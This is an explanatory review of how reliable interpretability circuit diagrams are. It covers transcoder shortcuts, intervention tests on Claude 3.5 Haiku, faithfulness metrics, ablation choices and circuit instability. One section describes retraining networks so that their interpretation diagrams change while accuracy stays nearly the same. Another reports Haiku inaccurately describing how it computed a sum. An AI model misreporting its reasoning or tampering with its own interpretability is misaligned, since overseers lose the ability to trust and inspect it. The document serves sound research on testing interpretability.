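In a one-week research sprint, Georg Lange and colleagues found that the usual training method can reward cross-layer transcoders for skipping steps in the model's computation. They posted the result on the forum LessWrong as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, and the machine-learning conference ICML lists a 2026 paper with the same title.

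A small network, built by hand, computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d, where each input is +1 or −1. The first layer has four units. One is ReLU(a − b − 1), which gives 1 if a is +1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. Another gives 1 only in the opposite case, and the other two do the same for c and d. The second layer adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. If both pairs differ, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and the output is 0.

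The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its eight working features formed a lookup table. Four detected the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly. The other four detected pairs that didn't differ and set the corresponding first-layer results to zero. A diagram of this transcoder would go straight from the inputs to the answer. But cutting the connection between the network's layers breaks the network, which shows that it uses two steps.

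The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because it depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. Suppose an early feature has activation 1, the setting c is 1, and the feature writes a vector of length 3 to its own layer. Before scaling by λ, the penalty is tanh(3), or 0.995. If the feature also writes a vector of length 4 to a later layer, the combined length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the penalty rises only to 0.9999. A separate feature in the later layer, writing the same vector at the same activation, would add tanh(4), or 0.999, which is about 200 times that increase.

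Lookup tables become impractical for larger problems. With ten pairs instead of two, the table would need 1,024 features for the "yes" combinations alone, while the network would need only 20 units in its first layer. The penalty would allow such a table, because few of its features are active at once, but a transcoder has a limited number of features. A transcoder is therefore probably most prone to shortcuts when a computation is small or very common.

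Lange and colleagues looked for signs of shortcuts in real models by training cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while the per-layer ones had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the positive contributions to the top output came from features in the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but they came fairly evenly from all layers with per-layer transcoders.

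This evidence is weaker than the toy example. A cross-layer transcoder is meant to use a single early feature in place of a chain of features that amplify the same information, so activity would move to the early layers even if the transcoder skipped no real steps. The two Gemma transcoders also came from separate projects and may differ in other ways. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

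They also give the example of Gemma completing a phrase from the MIT software licence with "sell". Here, per-layer transcoders contain abstract features that are also active on other prompts and can be used to steer the model. The cross-layer transcoder has no such features. One reader objected that the example shows only that the cross-layer transcoder missed a feature. Lange replied that the training method encourages such omissions and that the team was working on more cases.

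Another reader suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than +1 and −1, arguing that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange agreed that the test would be useful, but said that matching on new inputs would still not prove faithfulness. Two programs can both multiply any numbers correctly even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school. The disagreement is partly about what diagrams are for. The reader's test is enough if they only need to predict behaviour, but someone who wants to know whether a model reasoned or looked up the answer needs a diagram that includes the skipped step.

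A third reader had changed the penalty to count each layer's decoder vector separately. In transcoders for Qwen 3, this made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers.

### Changing the digits in a sum

Researchers can test a particular diagram by intervening on the model itself. The diagram of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 is a good candidate because it separates the calculation into paths that can be disrupted one at a time.

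In the diagram for 36 + 59, one path handles the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. A third path has medium precision. Together, the paths activate features for sums ending in 95, and Haiku answers "95". When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one, which is not what the diagram shows.

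There is a mathematical reason to expect a step like "6 + 9". A feature that adds a contribution from each number can't be active for every sum equal to 5 and no others. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums contain the same four contributions. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, although this doesn't prove that it uses the one in the diagram.

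Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the activations of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 or 9 suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size did the opposite. This is good evidence that the two paths are at least partly separate.

The diagram correctly predicts that the 5 will disappear, but not which digit will replace it. With "_6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "_9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into these digits.

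A test on a different kind of text gave a clearer result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 + 9" feature is also active when Haiku predicts the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The researchers chose which feature to add, and the last digit changed to match its label. The test also shows that the "6 + 9" feature does more than complete written sums.

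### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph has features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line begins, although the researchers had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line. Features for the sound of "it" activate the "rabbit" and "habit" features, which later promote the final word.

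The researchers suppressed both features and added one for "green" at different positions in the text. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line to suit "habit" instead. This supports the claim that the planned word affects how Haiku writes the line as well as its ending.

They then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature to 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. This is a broader test, but it doesn't show how often Haiku plans without intervention. In one example, the added feature was strong enough to break the rhyme, and Haiku ended the second line with "green" after a first line ending in "light". The suppression experiments are better evidence of what Haiku normally does because they change features that were already active.

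### Results that were almost guaranteed

Some successful interventions provide little evidence because the method almost guarantees the result. In an earlier example, a feature had activation 3, and each unit of activation added 2.5 to a later feature's input. Reversing the activation to −3 lowers that input by 15. With attention frozen, this drop follows from the same fixed weights the software used to draw the line. Ameisen and colleagues say that interventions are "nearly forced" to confirm direct lines, and are certain to do so when the range of altered layers ends at the target feature's layer.

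If the diagram shows A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the output, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically. Checking whether C and the output also change is more informative. They may stay the same because other parts of the model compensate or because the original model has no step from B to C.

For example, when Haiku is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressing the "Dallas" features makes the "Texas" features less active. This is weak evidence for the diagram if the line between them is direct. Haiku also then names other state capitals, which is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the output the most important evidence. They conclude that Haiku does work out the state but also uses a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a diagram with only one of these paths would be incomplete.

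The strength of the interventions is another problem. Setting a feature to zero often doesn't change the answer, so the researchers make its activation negative, sometimes several times its original size. In the acronym example, reversing "say _A" had little effect on "DAG", and a clear effect required multiplying its activation by −5. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this group has only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and that it affects the output only through "say DA_".

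Researchers may also need to add features at well above their normal strength. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their activation on a prompt that asked for a synonym. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, so they need stronger interventions to make up for the rest. They may be right, but a strong intervention can also put the model in a state it never normally reaches, where a feature may have effects it doesn't have in ordinary use.

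Reporting the layer range with the largest effect is a reasonable way to test whether a feature can affect the answer, but it exaggerates how well the diagram predicts the effect of an intervention chosen in advance. The researchers also held attention patterns at their original values, so the experiments leave out any effect the interventions would have had on where the model attends.

In their favour, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. They also tried to choose which cases to study before running these experiments, to avoid selecting only the cases where the interventions worked.

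### Testing the graphs more widely

Case studies can't show how often graphs are right, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method on larger samples. The simplest test, described earlier, checks whether the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original, which it did about half the time. The test checks only the output, and only on prompts that the original model got right.

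A second test checks the connections between features. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. They compared these changes with the graph's influence score for each pair of features, which includes indirect paths. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse. The influence scores also predicted which features mattered to the output better than direct lines or activations did.

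This is better evidence than a few chosen examples, but it has similar weaknesses. Each ablation covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so the method partly guarantees the effects on nearby features. The researchers also ignored the sign of each effect, because the influence scores have no sign. If the graph implied that one feature raised another by 2, but the first actually lowered the second by 2, the test would count this as a perfect match. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it doesn't test whether the graph gets the size of an effect right.

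In a third test, researchers make the same change in the whole local replacement model and in the original, then compare how the activations in later layers respond. One layer after the change, the responses were close but clearly not the same. Their cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4.

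The replacement model's response to a disturbance matches the original model's less closely with every layer. The direction of the response drifts gradually, while its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the error in size, because the original model can rescale a disturbance and the replacement can't. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so the real difference could be larger.

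Larger transcoders produce more complete graphs, but they did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. A graph with fewer error nodes is therefore not necessarily more faithful. Per-layer transcoders scored similarly on direction and had smaller errors after one layer, but in the largest ones the errors grew slightly faster after that. This test doesn't show that cross-layer transcoders skip steps much more often than per-layer ones.

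The researchers acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their successful case studies. This may be partly because the case studies are much easier tests. In them, the researchers usually change a whole group of features and check only whether the effects go in the right direction, while a faithful graph should predict the effect of changing any feature at any layer. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their diagrams may be accurate "at a very coarse level". The measurements support this conclusion for effects a few layers away, but they give much less reason to trust a long chain of steps.

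### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

Circuits made by pruning may also misrepresent the model's computation, even when the model was designed to be easy to prune. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports a replication of Gao and colleagues' main results on sparse transformers and presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect the model's true computations.

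One way to test a pruned circuit is to look at prompts the model gets wrong. If the circuit shows how the model chooses an answer, it should choose the same wrong ones. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on several tasks, including the one in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with one of two names. On 100,000 prompts, the model gave the wrong name the higher score 884 times. These are the results when everything outside the circuit has its average activation:

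| Circuit | Size | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Learned mask | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two possible answers, so tossing a coin would reproduce about half of the model's errors. Most of these circuits reproduce far fewer because they usually give the correct name when the model gives the wrong one, so they explain the model's mistakes poorly.

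Ordinary scores barely reflect a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors, because those errors are so rare. In a separate experiment, an ACDC circuit agreed with the model on 98.7% of the prompts the model got right and 9.3% of those it got wrong. At a rate of 884 errors per 100,000 prompts, these figures would still give an overall agreement of about 97.9%.

The circuits did not have this problem on every task. When a small model completed Python documentation, a circuit found with integrated gradients reproduced 69.4% of its errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. On school science questions, part of the gap arose because the model's errors tend to be close calls, which even a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, several of the gaps on these questions shrank. The gap remained large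 on the name task, where the circuit made by hand still matched 94.9% of the correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors.

The test doesn't apply directly to attribution graphs, because the local replacement model reproduces every output exactly, including wrong answers. A more informative test would be to simplify the graph of a wrong answer the way researchers simplify graphs for publication, and check whether the remaining features still favour that answer.

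### Trying to repair the circuits

Zhang and colleagues first tried to make ACDC preserve more errors. When errors counted for half of the weight in the search, the circuit reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but its agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. When they searched with 500 errors and 500 correct answers, the circuit reproduced 44.2% of errors and its agreement on correct answers was 91.4%.

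They also changed the values that replace the parts outside the circuit, using averages or samples from prompts the model got wrong. This reproduced more errors, but adding a constant to the score of the repeated name, which is usually the wrong answer, did at least as well, although it doesn't explain how the model makes its mistakes.

A program might predict a model's wrong answers from the structure of its attribution graphs without identifying what caused them. For example, if hard questions produce graphs with more error nodes or fewer strong paths, the program could learn this pattern and predict mistakes quite accurately, even if the nodes it relied on had no part in causing them. Showing that those nodes did contribute would require changing them and seeing whether the answer changes.

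Zhang and colleagues tested their most successful repair this way. The repair added 63 combinations of head and text position to the handmade circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Similar random additions reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Adding a constant to the repeated name's score reproduced only 20.4% at the same agreement on correct answers.

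The added heads also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives "a bone" to someone. The right answer is "Sara", but the model ranks "Courtney" higher. The original circuit contains heads that stop the model from repeating a name, and the added heads change the effect of those heads depending on the object. When the researchers replaced the information from the object word with that from "snack", the larger circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 errors that it had reproduced and the original circuit had not. When they also held the name-suppressing heads at their values from before the replacement, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared.

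The object helped cause many of the mistakes. Someone explaining how the model finds the right name could easily leave it out, because the object shouldn't affect who receives it.

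## How much does a diagram change with the method, the examples or the weights?

To run a circuit alone, researchers replace every activation outside it, and the replacement they choose affects how good the circuit looks. They can use zeros (zero ablation), averages over a set of prompts (mean ablation) or values from one other prompt (resample ablation).

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, whether or not it matters for the task. In the indirect-object sentences, that includes the information that a name should come next. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever the prompts have in common, such as their grammar. But a mean can be a value the component never produces. If a head outputs +1 for one order of names and −1 for the other, its mean is 0. Resample ablation always uses a value the component actually produces, but that value carries information from the other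 prompt.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much the information in the replacement values can matter. It tests a published circuit that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole model, about a third of the answers were right, as with guessing. With resample ablation, the circuit got none right, because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport and favoured that sport. The original study of the circuit only aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, so this score doesn't refute it.

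### One circuit with many scores

Researchers also choose whether to ablate whole nodes or single edges, and whether to do so at every token position. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

Miller and colleagues then retested the 26-head circuit from GPT-2 small, which had originally recovered 87% of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as edges at particular positions but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at those positions instead, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower with ablation at every position than at particular ones. Some combinations of these methods gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

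Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. When Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages, the scores were much higher, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

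Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that these extreme scores are mostly harmless. Even when they found a separate circuit for each prompt, the scores varied widely. The worst scores came from prompts where the model's own logit or probability difference was close to zero, like the 0.1 above. The actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This convincingly explains the outliers, but a small gap can still matter on these prompts because the model is close to switching its answer.

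Even when we know the program a model runs, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program. One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit needs the edge, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the edge out. Conmy and colleagues had tested three methods based on resample ablation against the zero-ablation circuit, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. All three scored perfectly when compared with the resample-ablation circuit.

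Each version explains something different. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if it should only explain which name the model outputs.

### Which published circuits pass formal tests?

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests:

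- **Equivalence** tests whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour. On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to get the better score. With the tolerance Shi and colleagues used, the circuit has to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence** tests whether the behaviour is located in the circuit. After removing the circuit, they check whether the rest of the model still scores higher or lower on the same prompts as the full model. If it does, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.
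- **Minimality** tests whether every edge is needed. They add random paths to the circuit and measure how much the score changes when they remove an edge from one of them. Removing a real edge should matter more than removing at least 90% of these random ones.

They applied the tests to two compiled transformers and four circuits that people had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
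|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year ("from 1517 to 15") | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect-object and later-year circuits are the only ones from GPT-2 small, and the induction and documentation circuits are from much smaller models. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, could be removed without making either circuit less faithful.

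The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the model but ignores the margin. It therefore fails a circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every prompt and passes one that is far better on half the prompts and far worse on the rest. Passing the first two tests means only that the data didn't show a failure, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit passes.

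They also compared the four circuits with random ones. The induction and documentation circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 30% of the model's edges, and the two from GPT-2 small were more faithful than even those that contained 90%. The four circuits are clearly not arbitrary selections of edges, even though none passed all three tests.

Strangely, for both GPT-2 circuits, removing only the circuit by replacing its activations with those from an altered prompt did more damage than replacing the whole model's activations. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

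### One task, several circuits

Most task-level diagrams average scores over many prompts, which assumes that the model handles all of them in roughly the same way. Wu and colleagues tested this assumption by finding a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, written from several templates. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

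In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between the groups. Random error probably doesn't explain this, because it would have reduced the overlap within the groups too. Circuits also differed between templates on two other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits for individual prompts with a different method, which looks for the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, while Pythia's depended on smaller changes in wording. The GPT-2 result fits Miller and colleagues' finding that the handmade GPT-2 circuit scored consistently higher when the repeated name came first.

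When Franco and colleagues gave models the same task in four languages, the circuits shared many components, but the signals between them often depended on the language. A diagram with one box per head could look much the same in each language and not show that the signals had changed.

A diagram that averages scores over many prompts may show a circuit that no prompt uses. Suppose half the prompts depend on connection P and the other half on connection Q, and each connection scores 1 where it matters and 0 elsewhere. Both average 0.5, so the diagram shows them as if they worked together. If only 5% of prompts depend on Q, its average is 0.05 and it will probably be left out of the diagram.

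Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. When they tried to use a circuit from one prompt to make the model favour plural verbs on another, the model favoured singular verbs instead. A complete circuit might still be possible if most phrasings share a few mechanisms, but nobody has shown how many mechanisms there are. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit.

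They also tested whether the sparse models from Gao and colleagues merge the circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates increased as the models got sparser. But on the quotation-mark task, overlap with a different task increased about as much, so the models may just be reusing the same neurons for more purposes.

### Drawing a new sample of prompts

A new sample of prompts can change the diagram, even when the prompts are of the same kind. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, using edge attribution patching and integrated gradients to find the circuits. In one test, they made new datasets with the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset, so that some appear several times and others not at all.

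| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Answers that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.56 means that two circuits of 100 edges each share about 72 edges. The circuits from the Llama models were less stable than those from GPT-2.

The figure for paraphrases is surprisingly high, given that Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap between some templates. One likely reason is that Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts. They also didn't paraphrase the subject–verb sentences, the task on which Wu and colleagues found the clearest split.

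Part of the instability comes from the model itself, because an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Choosing edges by a cutoff then makes small differences look large. If the cutoff is 0.50, an edge that averages 0.51 on one sample and 0.49 on the next appears only in the first diagram.

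The settings of the method can matter even more. On the later-year task, one group of settings produced a circuit of 28 edges for the instruction-tuned Llama, and another produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086). Yet they reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with errors on 19% and 20% of prompts, so the usual score would give no reason to prefer either diagram.

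Better estimates can remove some of this variation. Integrated gradients gives equal weight to the gradient at every step between the altered prompt and the original. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 9 in the first step and to 10 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 0. Integrated gradients multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 10 × 0.5 = 5. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change in that step, which gives 9 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 9. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, and the circuits their method found from different samples overlapped about as much as those from integrated gradients, and often more.

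Seth and colleagues describe circuits from this family of methods as highly stable across samples, which seems to contradict Méloux and colleagues. But the toolkit from Seth and colleagues scores heads, MLPs or neurons, whereas Méloux and colleagues compared the edges between components. Two diagrams can contain the same components and connect them differently, so both descriptions may be accurate.

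*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses stability to choose which components belong in a circuit for an image network. The method repeats the search on many randomly reduced versions of the dataset and includes only components that are selected often enough. It makes no decision about borderline ones. Across 40 random seeds and 100 ImageNet classes, the circuits were highly stable, partly because the method leaves out the components most likely to change.

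### Eighty-five perfect circuits

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. They found that there is usually no single right circuit, so more data and better estimates often would not reveal one.

The main example Méloux and colleagues use is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and accept either. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

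They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels per circuit. One neuron can have two labels because its label depends on which activations count as "on". For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if anything above 0.25 counts as "on", and AND if only values above 0.75 count.

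Interventions also failed to single out one algorithm. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect only if changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

These numbers probably exaggerate the disagreement, because many of the 85 circuits presumably differ only by a connection or two. XOR also has just four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so it rules out few explanations. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But a network with a more realistic task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

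If several incompatible diagrams pass every test, a researcher who finds one of them has no grounds for calling it the explanation. The other diagrams describe different steps, or put the same steps in different neurons. Méloux and colleagues point out that choosing the simplest diagram doesn't solve this, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

The usual reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If two diagrams both let an engineer predict what the model will do and work out how to change it, the engineer can use either. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and give the same predictions. Two diagrams of a language model can also both be true if they describe it at different levels, as when the boxes are attention heads in one and features in the other.

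This reply works well for differences of level, but Méloux and colleagues excluded those by comparing explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. It also works for diagrams that each show part of a mechanism, such as one of the two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin". It works less well for the question of whether a step happened at all, which remains open if one diagram includes the step, another omits it, and both pass the same tests.

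### Training a network to change its diagram

So far the model has stayed the same. Nanfack and colleagues instead tampered with the weights of image networks. They continued training a finished network to minimise

α × (fooling loss) + (1 − α) × (preservation loss)

The preservation loss is low when the modified network gives the same outputs as the original. The fooling loss is low when the interpretation has changed as intended, and α sets the balance between the two losses.

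Their first attack targeted feature visualisations, the pictures inside the boxes. They trained all the filters in one layer of AlexNet to respond strongly to images close to two chosen photographs. When an optimiser generated a picture for each filter, nearly all the pictures showed the same pattern. The photographs that most activated the filters changed too. AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 56.5% to 56.0% when they attacked the last convolutional layer, and to 55.7% for the layer before it.

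The tampering changed the circuits much less. In the diagram of one filter in the last convolutional layer, at least half of the filters shown in each earlier layer stayed the same. When the researchers pruned that filter's circuit to 30% of its kernels, the filter's picture looked much like the original again. A reader who compared the full and pruned versions could have noticed the tampering.

The second attack targeted the circuit itself. It kept the chosen filter's picture roughly the same but lowered its most important kernels in the ranking that decides which ones appear in the diagram. Nanfack and colleagues attacked ten filters, one at a time, in each of three AlexNet layers. Accuracy stayed about the same. Outside the chosen filter's layer, the new ranking of kernels correlated only weakly with the old one. The new diagrams showed mostly different filters but still looked plausible.

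A changed diagram may still be accurate, because the training also changed the network, and the filter may have come to depend on other kernels. The filter's responses in the new circuits were about as close to the original as before the attack, at least when the circuits kept more than half of the kernels. But a circuit that large may still contain many of the old kernels, ranked lower. The drawings show only the top four filters per layer, so they can change almost completely while the underlying circuit changes much less.

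The attack requires control over training, and it was less successful when Nanfack and colleagues tried to change several circuits at once without losing accuracy. It targeted one attribution score, so a diagram made with a different score might change less. Still, it shows that two networks with the same design and nearly the same accuracy can have very different diagrams.

### Checks that expose an unstable diagram

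The most direct check is to remake the diagram with new samples. In their variance analysis, Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They describe this threshold as tentative, and their own average was only 0.56. The overlap treats all edges equally, so a circuit with a stable core and a changing fringe can get a low score. Showing how often each edge appeared would reveal the core. An edge found in 98 of 100 samples is more trustworthy than one found in 55, even if both have the same thickness in the published diagram.

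Researchers can also vary the method, by trying another type of ablation or another way of combining scores. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average, and testing edges if the diagram shows edges. Seth and colleagues' toolkit runs six diagnostics with matched baselines rather than relying on one score. To find out whether a diagram applies to a whole task, researchers need to test it on templates they didn't use to make it.

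Stability alone doesn't show that a method finds good circuits, because a method that kept the same hundred edges for every model would have a perfect overlap of 1. Comparing the circuit with random ones of the same size would reveal this problem. Shi and colleagues build 100 random circuits, adding paths from the input to the output until each has the required number of edges, and count how many are less faithful than the circuit under test. If fewer than 90 are less faithful, the tested circuit's particular nodes and edges explain little.
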